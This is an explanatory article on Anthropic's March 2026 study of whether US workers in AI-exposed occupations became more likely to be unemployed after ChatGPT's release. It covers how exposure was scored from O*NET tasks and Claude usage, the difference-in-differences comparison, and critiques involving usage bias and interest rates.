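# Unemployment in AI-Exposed Occupations Since ChatGPT: Anthropic's March 2026 Finding

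## The finding and the statistics behind it

In March 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude language models, published a study of whether US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had become more likely to be unemployed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compares the quarter of workers with the highest exposure (the exposed group) with the 30% whose occupations had no measured exposure (the unexposed group). The exposed group's unemployment rate rose slightly relative to the unexposed group's, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero given the noise in the survey data. The paper also reports tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed jobs.

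Anthropic self-published the paper as a working paper on March 5. Massenkoff and McCrory thank four outside researchers for comments on earlier versions. Three days later, Anthropic corrected a chart of young workers' job starts that had the two groups' labels swapped, as the trade site TechInformed noted. The correction did not affect the unemployment result. McCrory repeated that result in July 2026 using newer government data, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune.

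### Who counts as unemployed

The study's unemployment figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask what each member aged 16 or over was doing in one particular week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. They never ask people whether they are unemployed. They put a fixed series of questions about work and job search, and a computer program does the sorting, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains. (The Bureau, BLS for short, is the Labor Department agency that publishes the results.)

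The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines these categories more strictly than everyday speech does. One hour of paid work during the reference week makes a person employed. An unemployed person did no work that week, was available to start a job, and within the past four weeks took at least one step that could have led directly to a job offer, such as sending an application or calling an employer. Reading job advertisements doesn't count. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back are unemployed even if they aren't searching. Everyone else is out of the labor force, mostly students and retirees but also people who would like a job and have stopped looking for one. Receiving unemployment benefits doesn't affect how a person is classified.

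The CPS classifies unemployed people by the last job they held, a rule set out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey*. It classifies employed people by their main job. A laid-off programmer who is looking for work counts as an unemployed programmer. If she takes bar shifts while she keeps looking, she counts as an employed bartender, and if she then loses that job, as an unemployed bartender. Either way, she has moved from the exposed group to the unexposed one in Anthropic's comparison.

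Unemployed people are classified by their last job, so those who have never worked belong to no occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 610,000 of them in March 2026, about one in twelve of the 7.3 million unemployed. They raise the national unemployment rate but not the rate for any occupation, so occupational rates leave out new graduates who have never held a job.

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, meaning the employed and the unemployed together. An occupation's rate works the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026) gives 16,563,000 people employed in office and administrative support in March 2026, and 649,000 unemployed people whose last job was in that field:

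649,000 ÷ (16,563,000 + 649,000) = 3.8%

Suppose employers cut 100,000 of these jobs. If all 100,000 people start looking for work, the rate climbs to 4.4%. If they all give up looking, or all find work in another field, the rate stays at 3.8%, because they are no longer counted in either the top or the bottom of the fraction.

Unemployment rates for single occupations are also volatile, because each month's figure for one field rests on a small part of the sample. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the rate rose from 3.1% to 3.9% in computer and mathematical occupations but fell from 5.9% to 2.7% in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Someone could easily pick a field and a pair of months to show unemployment either rising or falling. Massenkoff and McCrory smooth out much of this variation by pooling many occupations and several years of monthly data.

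### Why unemployment and not jobs or job postings

Other researchers have used different measures to look for AI's effects. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab track the mix of occupations, reasoning that any important restructuring of the economy would change it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment levels in payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Others have used databases of job postings.

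Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment because they think it comes closest to measuring harm, since an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. They argue that a drop in postings for an exposed role need not hurt anybody if openings in a related role make up for it, and that a drop in an occupation's employment is also ambiguous because its former workers may be doing something else, perhaps something better. Unemployment was also a practical choice because the CPS records unemployed people's last job, which lets an economist assign them an exposure score. This is impossible with the national rate alone.

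The argument also depends on the premise that most of the harm AI could do to workers would "arguably" include a period of higher unemployment while displaced people look for new work. That seems right for mass layoffs, but it is less certain for people who stop looking, quickly take a worse-paid job, or are never hired. Regardless of AI's effects, many people who want a job are not counted as unemployed. In November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 6.9 million Americans were unemployed and another 5.5 million were outside the labor force but said they wanted a job.

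Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found that, after allowing for shocks to individual firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. That decline is compatible with a flat unemployment rate if enough of the young people who would have held those jobs are studying, working elsewhere or not looking for work. The Anthropic result covers only people who held an exposed job, lost or left it, and are still searching, so it can't settle whether AI has changed the job market as a whole.

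### What it means for a job to be exposed

Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by listing its tasks, deciding which of them a language model could do or speed up, and scoring the job by how much of it those tasks make up. In Massenkoff and McCrory's example, a teacher is less exposed than someone whose entire job can be done remotely, because AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom. Their own measure, observed exposure, also requires that people already use Claude for the task at work. Computer programmers score highest, followed by customer service representatives, and data entry keyers are also near the top. Cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers score zero.

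A high score does not mean the job will disappear. If a language model halves the time it takes to write a report, an employer might keep only half the writers, or might ask for twice as many reports. Economists have misjudged this before, as the paper notes in its opening.

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder ranked 817 occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad. He concluded that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable or would be within a decade or two. He admitted that the ranking was his own judgment, but he and the economist Alan Krueger later reached a similar total with a different method. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* reports their household survey, which used both workers' own answers and the ratings of professional coders. Every version gave a total of roughly 25%.

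Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's offshoring-risk scores to a decade of employment data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between risk and job growth. The technology did make people in the high-risk occupations much more likely to work from home, inside the United States. According to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), Ozimek had data for 26 occupations in Blinder's highest-risk tier. Fifteen had added jobs and eleven had cut them, with losses of fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

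Massenkoff and McCrory say that most of the vulnerable jobs kept growing at a healthy rate. That is a fair summary, though 15 out of 26 is not a large majority, and Blinder wrote in his abstract that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move offshore. Some of the jobs did shrink, including data entry. Blinder had given data entry keyers and computer programmers the maximum score of 100, and both occupations are now near the top of Anthropic's list. We can't infer from the offshoring episode whether AI will follow the same pattern, since a job that someone in another country could do differs from a job that software could do. But the episode does show that an accurate measure of vulnerability can be a poor guide to what happens next, so there is good reason to look at what has happened to the workers.

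### Why compare two groups, and why from November 2022

The national unemployment rate is not much help in isolating AI's effect on jobs. It fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026. Over the same year the share of adults with a job also fell, from 59.6% to 59.3%, because fewer people were in the labor force. Massenkoff and McCrory note that trade policy and the business cycle could also affect such figures. They contrast AI with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment jumped so sharply that the cause was clear without statistical analysis. They think AI may be more like the internet or the growth of trade with China, whose effects on employment economists still dispute.

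Comparing workers in exposed and unexposed occupations helps separate AI's effect on unemployment from other causes. A downturn that adds one percentage point to the unemployment rate of both groups leaves the gap between them unchanged, whereas layoffs concentrated in exposed jobs would widen it. The gap would also stay the same if AI raised unemployment everywhere by the same amount, but Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute such a rise to AI, since current systems leave many tasks untouched. The method also relies on other shocks hitting the two groups about equally, but the pandemic raised unemployment far more among the unexposed, who are more likely to work in person.

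The comparison also needs a date to separate before from after. Researchers usually choose ChatGPT's release because it gave the general public a capable language model almost overnight, for reasons unrelated to the state of the job market. Massenkoff and McCrory use the three months before the release, August to October 2022, as the baseline for both groups of workers.

ChatGPT's release marks when people could start using the technology, but employers did not reorganize work around it immediately. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors cite a survey in which 46% of US adults were using language models at work by the middle of 2025, two and a half years later. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, write that there is no consensus on when any effect should have begun, and suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplace use was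 widespread enough for one to be detectable among new graduates. If they are right, most of the months that Anthropic's March paper counts as "after" came too early to show such an effect. The paper plots the unemployment gap over time, so a sudden late jump would be visible there. It would be harder to see in the paper's average, because a one-point rise confined to the last quarter of the period would raise the average by only a quarter of a point.

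## How the study measures a job's exposure to AI

Massenkoff and McCrory needed a score for every occupation to sort workers into exposed and unexposed groups. Their measure, observed exposure, combines a government list of the tasks in each job, 2023 ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and records of what people use Claude for. If the scores are wrong, some workers are put in the wrong group, which makes the comparison of unemployment rates less accurate.

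### From a list of tasks to a single score

The list comes from O*NET, the occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It breaks each of about 800 occupations into roughly twenty tasks. One task is authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies.

The ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored every O*NET task for theoretical exposure, or β. A task gets a β of 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It gets 0.5 if the model would need extra software built on top of it to do this, such as tools to look up information or process images, and 0 if even the extra software would not be enough. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced the commonly used ratings. They are based on a model that can take in no more than 2,000 words at once and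 has no access to recent facts.

The usage records come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of datasets that the company has published since February 2025. Anthropic samples anonymized conversations, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) matches each one to the O*NET task it most resembles. Massenkoff and McCrory use the samples from August and November 2025. The November sample covers the 13th to the 20th, according to Anthropic's data documentation (2025). Both samples include conversations in the Claude.ai chat app and requests through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Where O*NET lists several tasks with nearly the same meaning, Massenkoff and McCrory split the count among them.

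They describe the scoring in words and leave the mathematics to an appendix. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, restate the formula. A task scores zero unless it meets two conditions: its β is at least 0.5, and the sample contains at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it, which is about 0.0025% of all traffic. A task that meets both gets a score between 0.5 and 1:

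task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of its use

Use is automated when a person hands the task over to Claude and augmentative when the two work on it together. The formula counts all API traffic as automated, on the reasoning that companies using the API have built Claude more deeply into their work. If a task has 600 Claude.ai conversations, a third of them automated, and 400 API requests, its automated share is (200 + 400) ÷ 1,000 = 60%, and it scores 0.8.

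The last step is to average over the whole job:

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × task score)

O*NET doesn't record how many hours people spend on each task, so Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate the share of time each task takes. The table shows the calculation for an invented occupation.

| Tasks in an invented occupation | Share of working time | Task score | Contribution |
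|---|---|---|---|
| People hand them over to Claude | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| People do them together with Claude | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Feasible, but with fewer than 100 uses | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Not feasible for a language model | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Observed exposure** | | | **0.55, or 55%** |

A language model could in theory speed up 90% of this job, but the job's observed exposure is 55%. Of the 35-point difference, 20 points come from tasks that hardly anyone uses Claude for, and 15 arise because augmentative use counts at half weight.

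A task's β and its volume of use determine only whether it scores above zero. Once a task has enough use, it scores the same whether its β is 0.5 or 1. A task with 99 work-related uses scores zero, while a task with 100 scores at least 0.5. A task with 100,000 scores no higher than one with 100 unless more of its use is automated.

### The most and least exposed jobs

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives rank second, mainly because companies increasingly use the API for tasks typical of the job. Data entry keyers, whose main job is to read documents and type in what they find, score 67%. Financial analysts are also near the top.

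The occupations in the unexposed group, which include motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and dressing room attendants, all score exactly zero. A single task above the threshold is enough to remove an occupation from this group, but most tasks fall below the threshold. Of the 17,992 distinct tasks in the file that Anthropic released, only 1,354, or about one in thirteen, score above zero.

Observed exposure across whole fields of work is far lower than β would suggest. Language models could theoretically speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative work, but observed exposure in computer and mathematical occupations is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capabilities". They say a feasible task might not show up in the data because of limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for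 special software, or the need for a human to check the result. For example, they never saw anyone use Claude to authorize drug refills, although the task has a β of 1 and they think that rating is right.

Comparing 94% with 33% exaggerates how much of the potential is unused. Massenkoff and McCrory write that Claude covers 33% of the field's tasks, but the figure is a weighted score in which a task that people do only together with Claude counts for half its time. A score of 33% therefore means that tasks with substantial Claude use take up between 33% and 66% of working time, depending on how much of that use is automated. People may well also be doing some of the remaining tasks with ChatGPT or another competing product.

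People mostly use Claude for tasks that Eloundou and her coauthors rated as feasible. Tasks with a β of 1 account for 68% of Claude use, and tasks with a β of 0 for only 3%. But β barely predicts which of the feasible tasks will pass the usage threshold. Mouchel and colleagues tested this on 1,863 tasks with a β of 0.5 or 1. Given one task that passed and one that didn't, β ranks them correctly about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), while chance would give 50%. The usage data therefore add information that the 2023 ratings lack.

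### A check against growth forecasts

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score of 75% would be projected to grow 4.5 points less than one with a score of zero. β alone has no such correlation with projected growth. They see the correlation with observed exposure as "some validation" of their measure because the Bureau's analysts made their projections independently, but they also call it slight.

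I think this test would have shown little even if the relationship had been strong, because it compares the measure with a forecast rather than with what has happened to workers. Massenkoff and McCrory note early in the paper that the government's occupational forecasts have been only slightly more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line. The test still suggests that the measure picks out roughly the occupations that labor market analysts are already pessimistic about.

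### Claude's users and the workforce

The usage data cover one company's product, and its users are not a cross-section of American workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but generate 32% of conversations in the Claude app and 52% of API traffic. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and generate 0.7% of conversations. An occupation can therefore score low because AI is of little use in it, or because its workers use a different product or haven't started using AI.

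Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters by estimating the same employment regression ten times, changing only the source of the usage data. The estimated effect of exposure on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. In the earliest data from the Claude app, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.22 points in the latest data. Using API data instead reversed the sign of the estimate, although the API estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

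They also adjusted the scores so that each occupation counted according to its share of the workforce instead of its share of Claude conversations. This removed 45% of the association with the Bureau's growth projections. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers also replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking.

These results are hard to apply directly to observed exposure. Yin and Ogut describe the measure as β weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, but in the formula above, the number of conversations matters only for whether a task passes the threshold. Programmers' heavy use of Claude therefore can't inflate their score indefinitely, and dividing by their overrepresentation probably corrects too much. The rankings don't match either. Customer service representatives rise 145 places after the adjustment, which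 they couldn't do from second place, where Anthropic's list has them. The general criticism still holds, because whether a task reaches 100 uses depends on who uses Claude.

It also depends on how many people do the task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, break the number of chats about a task into three factors:

number of chats = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time

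The threshold is the same regardless of how many people perform a task, so a task that millions perform can pass even if very few of them use Claude for it, and one that only a few thousand perform may fall short even if most of them do. Small occupations are therefore more likely to look unexposed than large ones whose workers use Claude at the same rate.

### What workers report

Bick and his coauthors avoid these problems by asking workers directly. They pooled four rounds of a nationally representative online survey from August 2025 to May 2026, each with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. Employed respondents saw the ten most important O*NET activities for their occupation and marked the ones they perform, then the ones they regularly use generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs.

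In the survey, 81% of programmers report using generative AI at work, which is consistent with their place among Anthropic's three most exposed occupations. Only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers, the other two occupations in the top three, report using it, both well below the average for all workers. These percentages measure how many people use AI, whereas observed exposure is a score for working time, so their levels aren't comparable. Still, it is surprising that two of the jobs Anthropic ranks as most exposed rank so low for reported use.

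Anthropic's measure may overrate these jobs' exposure. Bick and colleagues find that clerical and administrative workers generally use AI less than the theoretical ratings predict, and they suggest that confidentiality rules, standardized procedures and a lack of technical skills may limit their use. Or the survey may miss the kind of use that matters most for unemployment. If a company installs a Claude-based system to answer customers' questions, its remaining representatives may never use the system, and those who lost their jobs to it are no longer in the occupation to be surveyed. API traffic would include that system, but it would also include a tool that only drafts replies for a representative to check and send, and the formula would count both as fully automated. We can't determine from either source which explanation is right. If representatives and data entry keyers are not exposed,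 including them in the exposed group would tend to hide an effect on the workers who are.

The survey results fit the bottom of Anthropic's list better. Reported use is low in much of the physical and personal service work that scores at or near zero, at 11% for fast food and counter workers and 14% for janitors. Some results are odd, such as 61% for construction equipment operators, but the survey includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so a figure like this could be a fluke.

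Bick and his coauthors also identify a weakness in matching chat data to tasks. O*NET tasks describe an activity together with its purpose in a particular job, but the classifier usually has only the text of a conversation, not the user's occupation. In their example, an economics professor asks for help analyzing data for a research project. O*NET would describe this as researching a topic in her field, but a classifier might label the chat as data analysis, which O*NET doesn't list as a task for economics professors. The chat would then count toward some other occupation instead of hers. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats fall under editing written documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task.

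Across 332 broader work activities, the correlation between Claude's task shares and the survey's is 0.34. Much of the disagreement comes from a few categories with very large shares of the chats, and one category accounts for 61% of it (measured in squared differences). This should affect observed exposure less, because more chats about a task that has already passed the threshold change the measure little. Bick and his coauthors also used Claude data from March 2025, which predate the samples in Anthropic's study. Still, they name Massenkoff and McCrory's paper among those whose chat-based measures are "likely inaccurate".

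Even with better data, scoring whole occupations would group heavy AI users with non-users, because all programmers, for example, would get the same score. In the survey, occupation explained less than 20% of the variation in whether people used AI at work. No task had an adoption rate above 70%, so even where AI use is most common, many people do the same work without it.

### Old ratings and judgment calls

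Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the β ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023. A task that GPT-4 rated as infeasible then still scores zero, even if thousands of people now use Claude for it. Such tasks make up only 3% of Claude use so far, but excluding them will matter more as models improve.

Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, assuming a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. They also gave the models news reports and research as evidence, and weighted the answers to fit observed Claude use. Many occupations' scores changed substantially. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. These scores are also the judgments of language models, in this case fairly small ones, and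 no human experts have validated them. But they do show that updating β would raise some occupations' scores and lower others.

The same paper shows how much the number of exposed workers depends on the weight given to tasks that need additional software. Eloundou and her coauthors give these tasks half credit, which puts 36 million US workers in occupations with a theoretical exposure above 0.5. With no credit the figure drops to 5.5 million, and with full credit it rises to 74 million. Mouchel and his coauthors argue that no data can settle which weight is correct, because it is a choice about how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today. Observed exposure largely avoids this problem by requiring that people already use Claude for the task.

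The exposure measure relies on some arbitrary numbers, such as the cutoff of 100 uses and the choice to count augmentative use half as much as automated use. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that there are "judgment calls involved at every step". They tried many alternatives and report that the ranking of jobs hardly changed, with "exceedingly high" rank correlations between the different versions.

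That is a good answer to the worry about weights and thresholds, but all the versions use the same Claude data and β ratings, so they would share any error in either. Occupations can also move between groups a fair amount even when the rank correlation is high. Yin and Ogut compared occupations' shares of Claude conversations in the first and fifth releases of the Economic Index, fourteen months apart. The rank correlation was 0.85, yet 42% of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Most of the moves were to a neighboring quarter, but they still matter for a study that defines its exposed group as the top quarter of workers.

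Measures from different sources agree less closely. The correlation between Anthropic's occupation scores and the new index from Mouchel and his coauthors is 0.69, even though they fitted that index to Claude data. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' labor agency, describes a larger shift over time. Earlier measures of computerization and automation mainly identified lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while recent measures of AI exposure give high scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

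Exposure measures can disagree about individual jobs without changing the conclusion about the labor market. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, ran its analyses with five different exposure measures and reported consistent findings across all of them (EIG 2025). Even the estimates that Yin and Ogut present as unstable, 0.12 and 0.22 percentage points, are both small. A researcher looking for mass unemployment would reach the same conclusion with either estimate, but the difference matters when measuring a modest effect.

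## How unemployment was compared between exposed and unexposed workers

With a score for every occupation, Massenkoff and McCrory could sort the people in the CPS into groups. The survey uses census occupation codes instead of O*NET codes, and the Census Bureau revises its codes from time to time. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore converted the O*NET codes into a standard set of codes based on the 1990 census, so that a bookkeeper in the 2016 survey has the same code as one in the 2025 survey.

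Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, had already built the conversion table for the Economic Innovation Group's analysis. They average the scores of occupations that share a census code. They also tried rebuilding each occupation's score from its tasks, but plain averaging came closer to a benchmark they could calculate directly. Averaging hides some differences between occupations. If a census code covers one job with heavy Claude use and three with none, workers in all four get the same low score, and none of them count as unexposed.

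### Choosing and describing the two groups

It isn't clear how exposed a job must be before its workers are at risk. Massenkoff and McCrory ask whether 10% exposure would have any effect, and they cite three lines of research that give different answers. Gans and Goldfarb argue that if a job's weakest task limits the quality of its output, AI may not affect employment until every task is exposed. Hampole and colleagues argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but concentrating the exposure in a few tasks can offset this. Autor and Thompson emphasize how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

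Massenkoff and McCrory assume that AI will affect the workers with the highest average exposure first, so they look for a rise in unemployment among the top quarter. They compare this group with the 30% of workers who have an exposure score of zero, since workers with the same score can't be ranked to pick out a bottom quarter. Comparing the two extremes makes an effect easier to see if it grows with exposure, but it leaves out the other 45% of workers, so layoffs among them would not show up in the main estimate. If AI spreads quickly, jobs well below the top quarter could also become highly exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that a fixed score might then be a better cutoff.

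The two groups were very different before ChatGPT's release. From August to October 2022, workers in the exposed group on average earned 47% more and were about two years older. Women made up 54.4% of the exposed group and 38.8% of the unexposed group. The exposed group's share of white workers was 11 percentage points higher, and its share of Asian workers was nearly double. The largest difference was in education, with 17.4% of the exposed group holding a graduate degree compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

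### The arithmetic

Comparing the two unemployment rates directly would reveal little about AI, because workers in exposed jobs had lower unemployment long before ChatGPT. Difference-in-differences compares changes instead:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The table works through an example with invented numbers.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
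| Exposed group's unemployment rate | 3.0% | 3.5% | +0.5 points |
| Unexposed group's unemployment rate | 5.5% | 5.8% | +0.3 points |
| Gap (exposed − unexposed) | −2.5 points | −2.3 points | **+0.2 points** |

The unemployment rate rose by 0.5 percentage points among exposed workers and by 0.3 points among workers whose jobs involve little or no AI. Under this method, only the 0.2-point difference counts as an effect of exposure. The initial gap between the two groups doesn't affect the result, because the method measures only how much the gap changed.

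The month-by-month version repeats this subtraction for every month:

effect in a given month = gap in that month − gap at baseline

If the two rates are 3.3% and 6.0% one month, the gap is −2.7 points and the month's estimate is −0.2. If they are 3.6% and 5.7% the next month, the estimate is +0.4. Because monthly estimates vary like this, the pooled estimate averages all the months since ChatGPT's release. This average is steadier but doesn't show when a change happened.

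Economists usually calculate the pooled estimate with a regression. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, made a similar comparison using CPS data up to August 2025. Their basic equation, in words, is:

unemployment rate = occupation's usual level + month's common level + effect × (1 if the occupation is exposed and the month is after the release, otherwise 0) + noise

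The first term removes permanent differences between occupations, such as programmers' lower unemployment. The second removes anything that changes unemployment equally across all occupations in a given month. The "effect" is then the average rise in unemployment in exposed occupations relative to the others.

### What happened to the gap

Massenkoff and McCrory plot both groups' unemployment rates from 2016 onward. The largest movement by far came in 2020, when the unexposed group's rate rose much more than the exposed group's. Since the pandemic, the two rates have followed largely similar paths. On average, the exposed group's rate has risen slightly relative to the unexposed group's since ChatGPT's release, but Massenkoff and McCrory call this change "small and insignificant", and chance alone could produce it in a survey of this size. A relative rise would have had to be around one percentage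 point to be clearly detectable.

Massenkoff and McCrory then checked the result in three ways. First, they varied the cutoff for the exposed group from the median (half of all workers) to the 95th percentile (the top 5%). If AI were causing unemployment, the estimate should generally grow as the group narrows to the most exposed workers, although it would also become noisier. They report in a note that the impact was "flat or negative" at every cutoff, where negative means unemployment fell in the exposed group.

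This does not quite match the main text, which describes a slight increase. The cutoffs they tried include the top quarter, so the note should cover the main estimate. Most likely, "flat" includes small positive estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Alternatively, the check may have used a different comparison group, such as everyone below the cutoff. Either way, the two descriptions differ on the sign of an estimate too small to distinguish from zero, and neither suggests that unemployment rises with exposure.

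The second check covered workers aged 22 to 25, an age group in which other researchers had found falling employment. The unemployment rate for those in exposed occupations was flat. Neither the exposed nor the unexposed group includes young people who have never had a job, which weakens this evidence.

The third check used Labor Department data on unemployment insurance claims instead of the survey, and again showed no clear effect. Claims are administrative records, so they don't have the survey's sampling noise. But they omit unemployed people who don't qualify for benefits, including many new graduates. The occupational detail is also poor. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses the department's monthly report on claimants, which sorts people only into broad groups such as office and administrative support. If Massenkoff and McCrory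 relied on the same report, their third check could not separate data entry keyers from other office workers.

### Would the groups have moved together without AI?

Difference-in-differences relies on an assumption called parallel trends. Without AI, the two groups' unemployment rates would have changed by the same number of percentage points:

exposed change without AI = unexposed change without AI

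Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers look at whether the groups moved together before ChatGPT. In 2020 they clearly did not. Frank and colleagues calculate a measure of "unemployment risk" from insurance claims. Its average in food preparation and serving rose from 2.7% in 2015–19 to 15.5% in 2020–21, nearly six times as high. In computer and mathematical occupations it rose by about two thirds, from 3.8% to 6.4%. (These are not unemployment rates. The calculation multiplies a one-week count of claimants by four to approximate a month, which probably counts many people more than once, so the changes are more informative than the levels.)

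Chen and colleagues show how much this can distort an estimate. They compared occupations above and below the median on a measure based on Claude use, with data going back to 2010, and found that the two groups clearly did not follow parallel trends before ChatGPT. Their basic regression nevertheless estimated that exposure had raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of only 0.2. Much of that estimate probably comes from the long "before" period, which includes the pandemic. Unemployment in less exposed jobs was exceptionally high then, so its later return to normal makes exposed jobs look worse by comparison.

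They then used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. It compares each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose unemployment followed a similar path before ChatGPT, and gives more weight to the earlier months that best predict the later ones. These adjustments lowered the average estimate from 1.2 points to 0.2. The estimate's reliability depends on how close the match is, but a well-matched comparison group is clearly better than one whose unemployment was already moving differently.

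Massenkoff and McCrory avoid most of this problem by using August to October 2022 as their baseline, after the pandemic spike had passed. Unemployment in the two groups has followed similar paths since then, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it would have done so without AI. AI could have raised unemployment in exposed jobs while something else raised it by a similar amount in unexposed ones, leaving the gap unchanged.

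One reason to expect this is that a weak job market may raise each group's unemployment in proportion to its starting level. Suppose a slowdown raises both rates in the invented example by a fifth. The exposed group's rate rises from 3.0% to 3.6%, and the unexposed group's from 5.5% to 6.6%. The formula gives 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5 points, as if AI had protected the exposed workers. If AI had also raised the exposed group's unemployment by half a point, the two effects would cancel and the estimate would be zero.

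The figures from Eckhardt and Goldschlag fit this pattern. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth and by 0.30 points in the most exposed fifth. The difference of −0.64 points more likely reflects the kinds of people in each group than AI exposure preventing unemployment. Eckhardt and Goldschlag warn that differences in education heavily influence such comparisons. Massenkoff and McCrory could have tested this by comparing workers with similar education and earnings, but few people in unexposed jobs have graduate degrees, so close matches for many exposed workers would be hard to find.

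The comparison is also valid only if AI has no effect on the unexposed group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a firm that employs one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. AI starts doing a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that worker some of the low-skilled work and lays off one of the low-skilled workers. The person laid off lost a job because of AI but was not in an exposed occupation. If this happened widely, it would raise unemployment in the comparison group and make the effect on exposed workers look smaller than it was.

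Displaced workers could cause a similar problem by competing for unexposed jobs, but there was little sign of this by early 2025. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that highly exposed workers were changing occupations less often than before the pandemic, and that their chance of moving into less exposed work was well below its 2018 level.

### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and raised them at the fastest pace in four decades. If higher rates hurt office work more than manual work, unemployment would rise in exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

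Frank and colleagues find evidence for this in claims data from January 2015 to October 2025. Unemployment risk is usually much lower in exposed occupations, but the difference began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterward. Their regression showed a large, highly significant effect of AI exposure after the release when they ignored interest rates. Once they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the post-release effect was no longer significant and added almost nothing to the regression's explanatory power.

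This timing may explain why Massenkoff and McCrory found so little effect. Much of the rise in exposed workers' unemployment relative to unexposed workers had probably happened by August 2022, so it was part of the study's baseline. A researcher who used all of 2015 to 2022 as the "before" period could conclude from the same records that ChatGPT had raised unemployment.

Frank and his coauthors show that the gap and interest rates moved together, but this doesn't establish that interest rates caused the rise, because anything else that changed at similar times would produce the same correlation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reach a different view in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. They find that AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates on average, while construction, for example,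 has high sensitivity and low AI exposure. Their evidence is also limited because the sensitivity estimates cover broader occupational categories than the AI scores and don't distinguish young workers from old.

The two views imply opposite errors in Anthropic's estimate. If Frank and his coauthors are right, higher interest rates raised unemployment in exposed jobs, and the slight increase that Massenkoff and McCrory found overstates any effect of AI. If exposed jobs are less sensitive to rates, higher rates raised unemployment more in the comparison group and could have hidden an effect of AI.

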